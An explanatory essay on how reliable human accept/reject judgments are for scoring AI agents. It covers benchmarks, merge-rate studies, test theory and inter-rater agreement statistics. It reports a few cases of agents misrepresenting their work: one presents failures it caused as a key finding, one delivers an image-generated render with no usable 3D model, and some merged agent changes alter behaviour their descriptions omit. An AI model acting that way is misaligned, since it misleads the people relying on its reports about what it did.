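# How reliable human acceptance judgments are as ground truth for evaluating AI agents

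## How people judge the work of AI agents

An acceptance judgment is a person's verdict, accept or reject, on whether a piece of work is good enough to use as delivered. A software maintainer makes one when deciding whether to merge a code change, as does a client when deciding whether to pay for a logo or ask for another. Researchers now also use these judgments to measure AI systems. They give the system a real job, show the result to someone qualified, and record whether that person would accept it. The share of the work that the judges accept is the acceptance rate. Anyone who relies on this rate is treating the judges' verdicts as ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct. It is unclear whether the verdicts are reliable enough for this, because qualified people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts.

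AI agents carry out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs and editing documents. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a foundation model combined with a harness. The model selects the next action, and the harness is the software around it that supplies information, carries out the actions the model proposes, and handles memory and errors. To fix a bug, for example, the model might propose running the program. The harness runs it and returns the error message, the model proposes an edit, and the process continues until the agent hands in a deliverable, which is the finished work, such as a code change, a drawing or a report.

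A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do. The evaluators fix a set of tasks (a benchmark), run the agent on each, score the deliverables and report a summary, usually the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded. Readers need to know what counted as success to interpret that percentage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent in the July 2026 results scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects. The two benchmarks differ in their scoring as well as their tasks, because programs decide success on SWE-Bench Pro and people decide it on the Remote Labor Index.

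### Four ways of scoring finished work

**Automatic tests** are programs that run the deliverable, or inspect what it changed, and return pass or fail. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. The agent must build a feature that human developers once added, and its code must pass new tests for that feature without breaking what already worked. Tests can also cover office work. Xu and colleagues describe AutomationBench, where a program checks the final state of simulated business applications, including changes that must not have happened, and gives no partial credit. Tests are quick and cheap to rerun, but they check only what someone thought to test.

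**Item-by-item rubrics** break a task into separate criteria, and a person or a language model marks each one as met or not. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, has 2,593 criteria. The score is usually the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted. To turn that share into a pass or a fail, evaluators have to choose a cut-off. In MCP-Atlas, another benchmark in the survey by Xu and colleagues, an answer passes if it covers at least 75% of the required factual claims.

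In **pairwise comparison**, a grader sees two deliverables for the same task and picks the better one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts from 44 occupations compare unlabeled human and AI work, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could weigh qualities that are hard to put in a checklist, such as structure, style and relevance. Picking a winner is also easier than giving an absolute score, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that raters often agree more when they do it. Evaluators can use many such choices to compute an Elo score, a ranking number borrowed from chess.

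**An overall verdict**, or acceptance judgment, is a single decision about whether a competent recipient would accept the whole deliverable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows evaluators the client's brief, a paid professional's deliverable and the agent's attempt, and instructs them to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the attempt as the commissioned work. This is partly a pairwise comparison, because the agent's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's does, but an agent cannot succeed merely by beating another agent.

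### Why evaluators ask for an overall verdict

The usual criticism of tests is that working code can still be unusable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, illustrates this in a small study, *Research Update* (2025). It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

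Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems of code quality. One was also missing core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. METR describes the repair time as a rough guess, and four submissions are a very small sample. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than most software has, so a less demanding project might have accepted some of this work. No test covered documentation or readability, so a passing score gave no information about either. The same limitation applies to newer models, though the one tested here is now old.

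Tests can also reject correct solutions. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, an earlier programming benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests with this flaw. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, so the figure does not describe the whole benchmark. Even if every other problem were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the total. OpenAI later reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement, found roughly 30% of its tasks flawed, and withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

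Rubrics can include documentation, readability and anything else evaluators think to list, but scores on separate items don't reliably add up to a sound overall judgment. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project before choosing to use an overall verdict instead. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric items and still fail professional standards, particularly in design, where much of what a client wants is hard to specify.

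The research group Epoch AI ran into a related problem when it tested agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task had an employee submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like that can earn credit on many rubric items even though a key finding is invalid. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, some of them newer, took the same kind of test in November 2026, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

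In a pairwise comparison, the grader looks at the whole of each deliverable but picks a winner even when both are useless. In the first Remote Labor Index results, newer models generally beat older ones, which is a real sign of progress, but no agent completed even 3% of the projects acceptably. An employer deciding whether to give an agent a job would care more about that completion rate than about which model ranked higher.

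An overall verdict is useful because it matches the decision a user faces. A rater can reject a deliverable for a fault that no one foresaw, or accept one despite a fault that does not matter in context. Overall verdicts were also faster than pairwise comparisons on the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes for a verdict and 17.4 minutes for a comparison.

When raters apply their own standards, nobody else can inspect those standards, and raters also overlook things. Developers merged 73.5% of the agent-written code clean-ups studied in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026). Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks code quality, although the changes often removed old warnings too. Some also set off a security checker without any visible discussion of security. The developers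 may have seen the warnings and judged them harmless, or they may have missed them, and an outsider can't tell which from the decision to merge alone.

### One rater and a hundred deliverables

An invented example makes the statistical vocabulary easier to follow. An agent hands in 100 deliverables, of which exactly 30 are acceptable. (In a real evaluation nobody knows this number, which is why the evaluators need a person's judgment in the first place.) One rater, the person who gives the acceptance judgments, goes through all of them with these results:

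| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable work | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Unacceptable work | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable work that the rater accepts, here 21 of 30, or 70%. *Specificity* is the share of unacceptable work that the rater rejects, here 63 of 70, or 90%. This rater is fairly strict, rejecting 30% of acceptable work but accepting only 10% of unacceptable work.

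The *base rate* is the overall share of work that raters accept, here 28%. It equals an agent's acceptance rate when a study includes only that agent's work, but the two can differ when the study also includes work by other agents or humans. The base rate determines how often raters would agree by chance. For example, two raters who each reject nearly everything will agree on most items even if they read none of them.

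*Reliability* is how closely repeated judgments of the same work agree, whether they come from different raters or from one rater at different times. The table doesn't show this. If the rater judged the same deliverables again a month later, they could accept 28 again, but a substantially different set.

*Validity* is how far the judgment measures what the evaluation claims to measure. A rater who accepted every tidy report and rejected every untidy one would be very reliable, but of little use to a client who needed accurate figures. Validity also depends on the claim, since every verdict could be correct and the conclusion drawn from them still wrong. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply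 that AI could automate whole professions.

A *confidence interval* is a range around a measured rate that allows for chance variation in the sample. Evaluators usually choose a 95% interval, meaning that if they repeated the sampling many times and computed the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For 28 acceptances out of 100, the 95% interval is roughly 19% to 37%. METR's test result of 38%, from a small set of tasks, had a margin of error of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

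In the example, the interval contains the true figure of 30% and the observed rate is only two points away from it, but the rater's individual verdicts are much less accurate than this suggests. Seven of the 28 accepted deliverables are bad, so a company that used everything the rater accepted would find a quarter of it unfit. The rater also rejected nine good deliverables, nearly a third of all the good ones. In total, 16 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, so software that classified every deliverable correctly would appear to be only 84% accurate if evaluators scored it against this rater.

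The acceptance rate comes out nearly right because the nine wrongful rejections and the seven wrongful acceptances almost cancel. This is due to the mix of good and bad work, not the rater's skill. For a rater with this sensitivity and specificity, the errors cancel exactly only when 25% of the work is acceptable. If a weaker agent had produced 10 acceptable deliverables in 100, the same rater would have accepted 7 of those and 9 of the 90 bad ones, for a rate of 16%. If a stronger agent had produced 60 acceptable deliverables, the rater would have accepted 42 of those and 4 of the 40 bad ones, for a rate of 46%.

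A larger sample would not correct the rater's errors. With 10,000 deliverables in the original proportions, the observed rate would still be 28%, but the confidence interval would shrink to about one point either side and exclude the true rate of 30%. The errors also distort comparisons between agents, even when one rater judges them all. If the number of acceptable deliverables out of 100 rose from 10 to 60, a sixfold improvement, this rater would report a rise from 16% to 46%, which is slightly less than threefold.

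## What would make an acceptance judgment true or false

All the counts of the rater's mistakes in the example of the 100 deliverables depended on the assumption that 30 were acceptable. With real work, anyone who calls a verdict mistaken has to say what the verdict was about, and there are three plausible answers.

An acceptance judgment could be a claim about the work itself, such as whether the code does what the task asked. It could be a prediction of what a particular client or maintainer would decide. Or it could be one sample for estimating the proportion of qualified judges who would accept the work.

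Suppose ten qualified raters judge the same deliverable and seven accept it. If they are judging a fact, either three or seven of them are wrong. If they are predicting a client's decision, that decision settles who was right, but only part of the disagreement comes from rater error, because clients differ too. If clients differ as much as these raters do, three in ten would reject the deliverable, so a rater who makes the best possible prediction ("accept") will still be wrong 30% of the time. If the evaluation is meant to measure the share of raters who accept the deliverable, the result is seven in ten, and the three who rejected it made no error.

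In real software projects, the right verdict on a change can differ from the right prediction of whether it will be accepted. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code or close. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster. In a project called crewAI, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines. Nobody approved the change, and eight days later Devin closed it for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it. Unless the surrounding code had changed in the meantime, the verdict on the work should be the same for both pull requests, but the correct prediction was "reject" for the first and "accept" for the second.

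An agent's change to another project, wavesurfer.js, was supposed to store some audio data so that zooming would not recompute it. The owner took four minutes to merge the change, but the new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recomputes the data. "Accept" therefore correctly predicted what the owner would do, but it was false if it meant that the change worked.

### Two awkward deliverables

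Two good tests of the three meanings are a patch (a small code change) that is correct but badly written, and an attractive architectural render with no usable 3D model behind it.

| | Correct patch, poor style | Handsome render, no usable model |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the work | Acceptable, if the task asked only for working code | Unacceptable, if the brief asked for a model |
| Prediction | Depends on how strict the project is | Depends on whether the client opens the model file |
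| Share | Raters split because their standards differ | Raters split because only some of them checked |

Raters can agree on every fact about a patch and still disagree about whether to merge it. METR's maintainers, for instance, rejected some patches for code quality alone. An evaluator could make style a factual question by making the project's style rules part of the task, but would then have to give the agent those rules.

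The disagreement about the render is different. The Center for AI Safety found a case like this, in which GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator. If seven of ten raters accept such a render because they never opened the 3D file, the 70% measures how many raters failed to check. Most of the seven would presumably change their minds once they saw the 3D model. An evaluator can therefore learn something about professional standards from the split over the patch, but the split over the render mostly records an avoidable mistake.

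### From verdicts to capability

People usually want an acceptance rate because they want to know what an agent can do. Getting from one to the other takes three premises:

1. Capability means producing work that people would accept in practice.
2. A verdict in a study matches the verdict in practice.
3. The verdict depends on the work and not on who judges it.

**Capability and single attempts.** The main objection to premise 1 comes from a later METR study, larger than the one described earlier. Four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Each agent had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers normally receive comments and revise. METR therefore did not treat the rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on capability, and thought better prompting could fix many of the faults. Qi and colleagues cite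 earlier research that supports this caution. Projects in that research merged most pull requests written with Claude Code, but nearly half of those merges came only after a human had revised the work. A study that judged first attempts might have counted many of them as failures.

Giving feedback takes time, however. A maintainer who has to explain what is wrong with a patch has done part of the job, and someone who wants to hand over a task and walk away needs to know how often the first delivery is good enough. Premise 1 still holds if the evaluator reports the rate together with the number of attempts, the source of the feedback and the budget. The Center for AI Safety's latest results show that a single "attempt" can include repeated criticism and revision. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied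 or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project by default and $150 for Fable 5. The agents therefore had feedback, though none of it came from a client, and the resulting rate describes the model together with the critic and the budget.

**Hypothetical verdicts.** The maintainers in METR's study knew that nothing they accepted would enter their projects. They worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, and METR told them to ignore missing tests. They earned an hourly wage, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It is hard to say whether these conditions made them more lenient, because they would never have to repair the code, or stricter, because they did not need the feature. They rejected about a third of the human-written patches that the same projects had once merged, which is direct evidence that their verdicts differed from the projects'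 real decisions.

### Merge rates in live projects

An obvious response is to use real decisions, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does for 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, and the rest were still open. The merged share ranged from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. These decisions had consequences, so they avoid the objection to METR's study, but they also depend on a lot besides the quality of the work.

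Acceptance rates depend partly on which projects receive the agents' work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that change the configuration of servers, networks and access rights. Some developers submit an agent's work under their own names, leaving only traces of the agent in the change history. Within the same project, and after adjustment for size, tool and date, these pull requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones. Their overall merge rate was still higher, at 87.4% compared with 78.9%. Developers were using agents in projects that merge a larger share of all pull requests. Human pull requests were merged 86.2% of the time in projects that also received this agent work, and 75.6% of the time elsewhere.

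To illustrate the reversal, suppose one project merges 90% of human pull requests and 86% of agent pull requests, while a stricter project merges 70% and 66%, respectively. If humans split their pull requests equally between the two projects, their overall merge rate is 80%. If agents send 90% of theirs to the more lenient project, their overall rate is 84%, even though their rate is lower than the human rate in each project.

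The person who decides whether to merge an agent's work is often the person who ran the agent. In Qi and colleagues' sample, operators merged their own agent's work in 81% of merged pull requests for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. Most of these self-merges took less than an hour, and nearly all the fast ones had no written comments from humans. Operators can also discard bad attempts before opening a pull request, so those failures are missing from the data.

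Human authors also benefit from being able to merge their own pull requests. In five projects that Qi and colleagues examined closely, 80% of human pull requests were merged, compared with 41% of agent ones, almost all of which were Devin's. When the researchers counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 35% for humans and 39% for agents. Most of the apparent human advantage came from people merging their own unapproved work.

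A recorded review may not include any human judgment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, of the agent pull requests that received any review, 57.6% were reviewed only by AI agents and 8.1% only by humans. However, maintainers may read a change without commenting.

Failure to merge is just as ambiguous. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a hand-coded study in which most rejections of agent work were due to reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of rejections, and 37 of Devin's closures came with the agent's own automatic message after a week without activity. Barrak and colleagues could attribute only 3% to 6% of refused agent pull requests to an explicit rejection by a maintainer. That estimate rests on very few cases, and the true figure could be about twice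 as high, which would still be a small minority.

The submitter and the project largely predict whether a pull request is merged. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter were the dominant predictors of the outcome for both humans and agents. In Qi and colleagues' data, the acceptance rate rose from 33% to 84% with the proportion of earlier agent pull requests that a project had merged. Qi and colleagues detected no link between acceptance and the tests or measurements that came with a change.

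The researchers also ran the changes. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the speed-up, three improved less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. Of 23 rejected changes submitted with a reported measurement, the researchers confirmed the claim in six. So some merged changes fail, and some rejected changes work as described. These counts cannot show how well maintainers tell good changes from bad, because the two groups went through different tests and the researchers chose the merged changes partly because they were easy to run.

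Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that a study reproduces what projects do. This is only partly a fault in the study. METR's maintainers read every patch they were assigned, did not know whether a human or an AI had written it, and had to give a reason for each rejection. Live decisions often lack all three conditions. A careful study comes closer to what a competent maintainer would decide after a proper review, so it is the better guide to whether the code is good, though the code should also be run. For forecasting how much agent code will enter real projects, the live rate is better, with adjustments for the project and for who merges.

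### When qualified raters differ

Premise 3 fails if two competent people can carefully review the same work and reach different verdicts without either being wrong. Researchers who collect human labels for training and testing language software have debated for years whether this can happen. Aroyo and Welty proposed in 2015, under the name CrowdTruth, that a set of labels can reflect a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank (2022) brought this and related work together in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, where she defines human label variation as plausible differences between labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. A single correct answer makes much more sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" than for "Is this comment toxic?"

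Evidence suggests such variation is common, at least when people judge text. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysts attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. Choosing between two chatbot answers is probably more a matter of taste than deciding whether to merge a bug fix, so these proportions may not apply to code. They seem more likely to apply to logos and animations.

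Other researchers treat disagreement mainly as noise, a view that *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) contrasts with Plank's. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position. It treats disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise that better methods can remove, but considers disagreement that comes from the raters' own beliefs and experience worth recording. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that low agreement can reflect vague instructions, poor training or a subjective task, so a low figure doesn't show which kind of disagreement is present.

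The best defense of premise 3 is that acceptance judgments leave less room for taste than toxicity labels do. Raters have a brief and often a professional's version to compare with, and a project's maintainers share conventions. Evaluators can reduce the role of taste further by giving clearer instructions. That works for the render, because all raters can learn to open the file. It works less well for the patch, because instructions that dictate how much bad style to tolerate replace the raters' professional judgment with the evaluator's.

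Where variation remains, the evaluator can give up premise 3 and report the share of raters who accept. Plank recommends publishing each person's label instead of only the majority's, which can hide disagreement. Suppose that 60% of qualified raters would accept each of an agent's 100 deliverables. Averaging their verdicts gives an acceptance rate of 60%, but a large panel voting by majority would accept all 100. If only 40% of raters would accept each deliverable, the same panel would accept none. The individual verdicts would show readers that raters were divided on every deliverable.

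A share has its own drawback, which is that it is defined only for a particular pool of judges. "Sixty percent of maintainers of large open-source projects" and "sixty percent of people who can program" are different quantities, so an evaluator who reports a share has to say who counted as qualified.

### The true score, and how a consistent panel can be wrong

Reporting the share resembles a much older idea. Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, traces it to a paper from 1888 in which Francis Edgeworth applied the astronomers' theory of errors to the marking of student essays. Edgeworth suggested treating "the mean judgment of competent critics as the true judgment", and departures from that mean as errors. The idea grew into classical test theory, which Lord and Novick set out in its standard form in 1968. Brennan (2021) gives its central equation:

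X = T + E

X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. T is the expected value of X, meaning the average X would approach if someone could repeat the measurement indefinitely under the same conditions. The errors therefore average zero.

Let X be 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". If a rater would accept a certain patch on 80% of repetitions, then T, the average of X over those repetitions, is 0.8. Each acceptance has an error of +0.2 and each rejection an error of −0.8, so the average error is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The repetitions are imaginary, since a real rater would remember the patch. To deal with this, Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment in which someone answers the same question many times and has his brain washed after each answer.

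The definition helps separate two sources of disagreement. If one rater has a true score of 0.9 for the patch and another has a true score of 0.2, the gap is a stable difference in how they judge, while the first rater's occasional rejections and the second's occasional acceptances are inconsistency. The patch's true score averaged over the two raters is 0.55, which matches neither person's view. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds a statistical model on a similar distinction, between what each rater believes the correct label to be and how consistently the rater expresses that belief. A single shared truth is appropriate when the raters' beliefs coincide.

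A rater can differ consistently from others and still be mistaken. A rater who never opens the 3D file will accept the good-looking render every time, with a true score of 1 and no error in the classical sense. Asking for repeated judgments cannot expose this mistake, because the rater repeats it, but showing the rater the malformed model might. If the rater then changes the verdict, they had missed something; if not, they probably have a different standard.

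The same thing can happen to a whole panel. If ten raters all look only at the picture, they agree perfectly, and adding a thousand more who work the same way would not change the result, because averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. The word "true" is misleading here, since Lord and Novick define the true score by the verdicts themselves, regardless of whether the model is usable. A true score can therefore serve as ground truth for the share of accepting verdicts, but it establishes a fact about the work only if the raters' shared way of judging is sound, and their agreement is not evidence that it is.

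### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem with qualities such as intelligence and anxiety, which have no perfect measure to check a test against. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to investigate *construct validity*, or whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Researchers predict what else should be true if it does, then check those predictions. For example, an anxiety test should give higher scores before surgery than after a holiday. No single result is conclusive, and a failed prediction may mean that either the test or the theory is flawed.

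Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this approach to machine learning in 2021. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues apply it to evaluations of generative AI and distinguish four levels. In an acceptance study, the *background concept* might be the loose idea of useful work. The *systematized concept* would be an explicit definition, such as "a maintainer of this project would merge the patch at the first attempt, having read it in full". The *instrument* would be everything that produces the verdicts, including the raters, their instructions, the software they open the files in, and the rule for combining votes. The *measurements* would be the verdicts and the acceptance rate. Wallach and colleagues criticize AI researchers for often going straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves it unclear what they have measured.

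They also list several kinds of evidence for validity, and some of these translate into checks that an evaluator could run:

- *Content validity*: do the instructions cover everything the client needs, including files that the client will have to edit later?
- *Convergent validity*: do the verdicts agree with another sound measure of the same thing, such as running the code?
- *Discriminant validity*: do the verdicts stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the name on the pull request?
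- *Predictive validity*: do people go on to use the accepted work without having to repair it?

Live merge decisions seem to do poorly on the second and third of these, given the merged changes that brought no speed-up and the two identical deletions in crewAI. Too little has been published about most studies with recruited raters to tell how they do.

The Remote Labor Index shows why the explicit definition matters. The Center for AI Safety says the benchmark measures work of a quality that "a paying client would actually accept", which is a prediction about what clients would do. Mazeika and colleagues' instructions to the evaluators refer instead to a *reasonable* client, who would open the files. The two wordings probably lead to the same verdict for most projects, but they can lead to different verdicts on a faked render. A hurried client might well pay for it, while an evaluator following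 the instructions should reject it.

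## Agreement between raters and what it shows

Evaluators can rarely check a verdict against the truth, but they can compare it with another rater's. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement for GDPval. The two benchmarks are close once chance agreement is taken into account, so the higher figure doesn't show that the Remote Labor Index has much more reliable verdicts. The agents in its first results failed nearly every project, which makes agreement by chance very likely.

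### Correcting for chance

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into two categories. If we call the categories "accept" and "reject", Meg accepts two items and Owen accepts four. They both accept one item and both reject five, so their agreement rate is 60%.

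Suppose Meg still accepts 20% of items and Owen 40%, but each chooses which ones at random. They would both accept 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of items and both reject 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so they would agree on 56% by chance, only slightly less than the 60% on which they actually agreed.

**Cohen's kappa**, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, expresses the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest improvement possible:

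κ = (a − e) / (1 − e), where e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here a is the agreement rate, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of work each rater accepts, and e is the agreement expected by chance. For Meg and Owen, κ = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09. κ is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement. Meg and Owen gave 20 verdicts between them, 6 acceptances and 14 rejections. Two verdicts drawn at random from that pool would differ 44.2% of the time, and theirs differed on 40% of the items, so α = 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. With two raters and two verdicts the general formula reduces to:

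α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁)

where n is the total number of verdicts, d is the number of items on which the raters disagree, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of rejections and acceptances.

Alpha and kappa differ slightly for Meg and Owen, although James describes the two measures as equivalent for two raters with no missing verdicts. The gap grows when one rater is stricter than the other. If one rater accepts 10 of 100 deliverables and another accepts the same 10 plus 30 more, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.20. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own acceptance rate, whereas alpha uses the pooled rate, so a difference in severity lowers alpha more. Alpha seems the better choice for acceptance judgments because a stricter rater produces a lower acceptance rate. It also works with any number of raters and when some haven't judged every deliverable.

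**Gwet's AC1**, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance:

AC1 = (a − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2p(1 − p)

and p is the average share of work that the two raters accept. For Meg and Owen, p is 0.3 and γ is 0.42, which gives an AC1 of 0.31. That is more than three times their kappa, from the same twenty verdicts.

### When nearly everything fails

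Chance agreement between two raters rises as their acceptance rate moves away from 50%. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, calculate that two independent raters agree 50% of the time if each accepts half the items, 58% if each accepts 70%, and 82% if each accepts 90%. Two raters who each reject 90% of items at random also agree 82% of the time.

The first results of the Remote Labor Index were more lopsided than any of these. If two raters each accepted 2.9% of deliverables independently and at random, they would both accept about 0.1% and both reject about 94.3%. They would therefore agree 94.4% of the time, which is exactly the published agreement rate.

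The agreement rate would be high even if the two raters never accepted the same deliverable. If each accepted 2.9% of the work, they would disagree on 5.8% and agree on the other 94.2%.

### Is kappa unfair to careful raters?

Kappa can be close to zero even when raters agree on 95% of cases. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990, and many researchers have since concluded that kappa is at fault. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) argues that kappa's sensitivity to the base rate makes it "very unstable and often difficult to interpret".

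The objection has some force. When two evaluators open a corrupted file and reject it, neither is guessing, but kappa's chance term still counts much of their agreement as something luck could have produced.

Gwet instead imagined raters who are certain about some items and toss a fair coin for the rest. They can agree by chance only on items where at least one of them tosses a coin, and they match on those half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of items that involve a coin toss. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximated it by 4p(1 − p), reasoning that an even split between acceptances and rejections may be a sign of guessing. The approximation equals 1 when raters accept half the items and 0 when they accept all or none. The γ in the formula is half of this approximation.

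*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a 2013 paper that Gwet co-wrote, applied both measures to diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed in 88% to 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The paper considers it an advantage of AC1 that its values stay in line with the percentage of agreement.

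That is a doubtful advantage if the percentage is what needs correcting. Vach and Gerke point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is how often two independent raters with the same acceptance rate would *disagree*. For a given agreement rate, AC1 therefore rises as the base rate becomes more extreme, which is also when chance agreement is most likely. In one of their examples, two raters each accept 90% of items and never reject the same one. They agree on 80%, the lowest figure possible at those rates, and get an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. The two raters drawing lots at 2.9% would have an AC1 of 0.94.

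Kappa's critics are still right that its value depends on the work as well as the raters. Take two raters with the skill of the one who judged the 100 deliverables earlier: each accepts 70% of acceptable work and 10% of unacceptable work, and they make their mistakes independently. The same pair would produce these results on two sets of deliverables:

| Share of work that is acceptable | Agreement rate | Kappa |
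|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 0.38 |
| 2% | 82% | 0.07 |

The raters are equally good in both rows, so the second study's lower kappa doesn't mean its raters were worse, and its higher agreement rate isn't a reason to prefer that study.

But the low kappa fairly describes the second set of verdicts. When only 2% of the work is acceptable, just one in eight of the deliverables that either rater accepts is acceptable, because wrongful acceptances far outnumber correct ones. Kappa is a questionable way to rank raters by skill here, but it is a fair guide to how far to trust an acceptance.

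According to Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, experts disagree about which estimates of chance are legitimate, although almost all of them consider the uncorrected percentage the most flawed measure. The verbal labels often attached to kappa don't help much. The usual scale, from Landis and Koch, calls 0.00 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke object strongly to applying the labels to AC1, whose values are usually higher and would make the agreement between the raters drawing lots "almost perfect".

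### The Remote Labor Index

The first Remote Labor Index results, from October 2025, cover six agents and all 240 projects. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. Three evaluators independently judged each deliverable, and the majority decided whether to accept it. The acceptance rate, which Mazeika and colleagues call the "automation rate", ranged from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5% for Manus, or about two to six projects per agent.

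Evaluators applied the "reasonable client" standard and had to justify each verdict in writing. They were supposed to forgive a minor flaw in the agent's work if the professional's work had a similar one. They had a soft limit of 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average. That is quick for work on this scale, but their instructions told them to stop and reject a deliverable at the first flaw that made it unusable, and many of the flaws were obvious. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete.

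The paper's account of its evaluation doesn't define the 94.4% agreement figure. It could be pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of evaluators who gave the same verdict, or the share of projects on which all three evaluators agreed. According to an appendix, the team revised the instructions and audited the evaluators until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects, and the final instructions achieved 94.4%. The figure may therefore describe only a subset of the evaluation.

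The 85% agreement target was also easy to meet. Two raters who each accept 8% of deliverables at random would reach it, and two who reject everything would agree 100% of the time.

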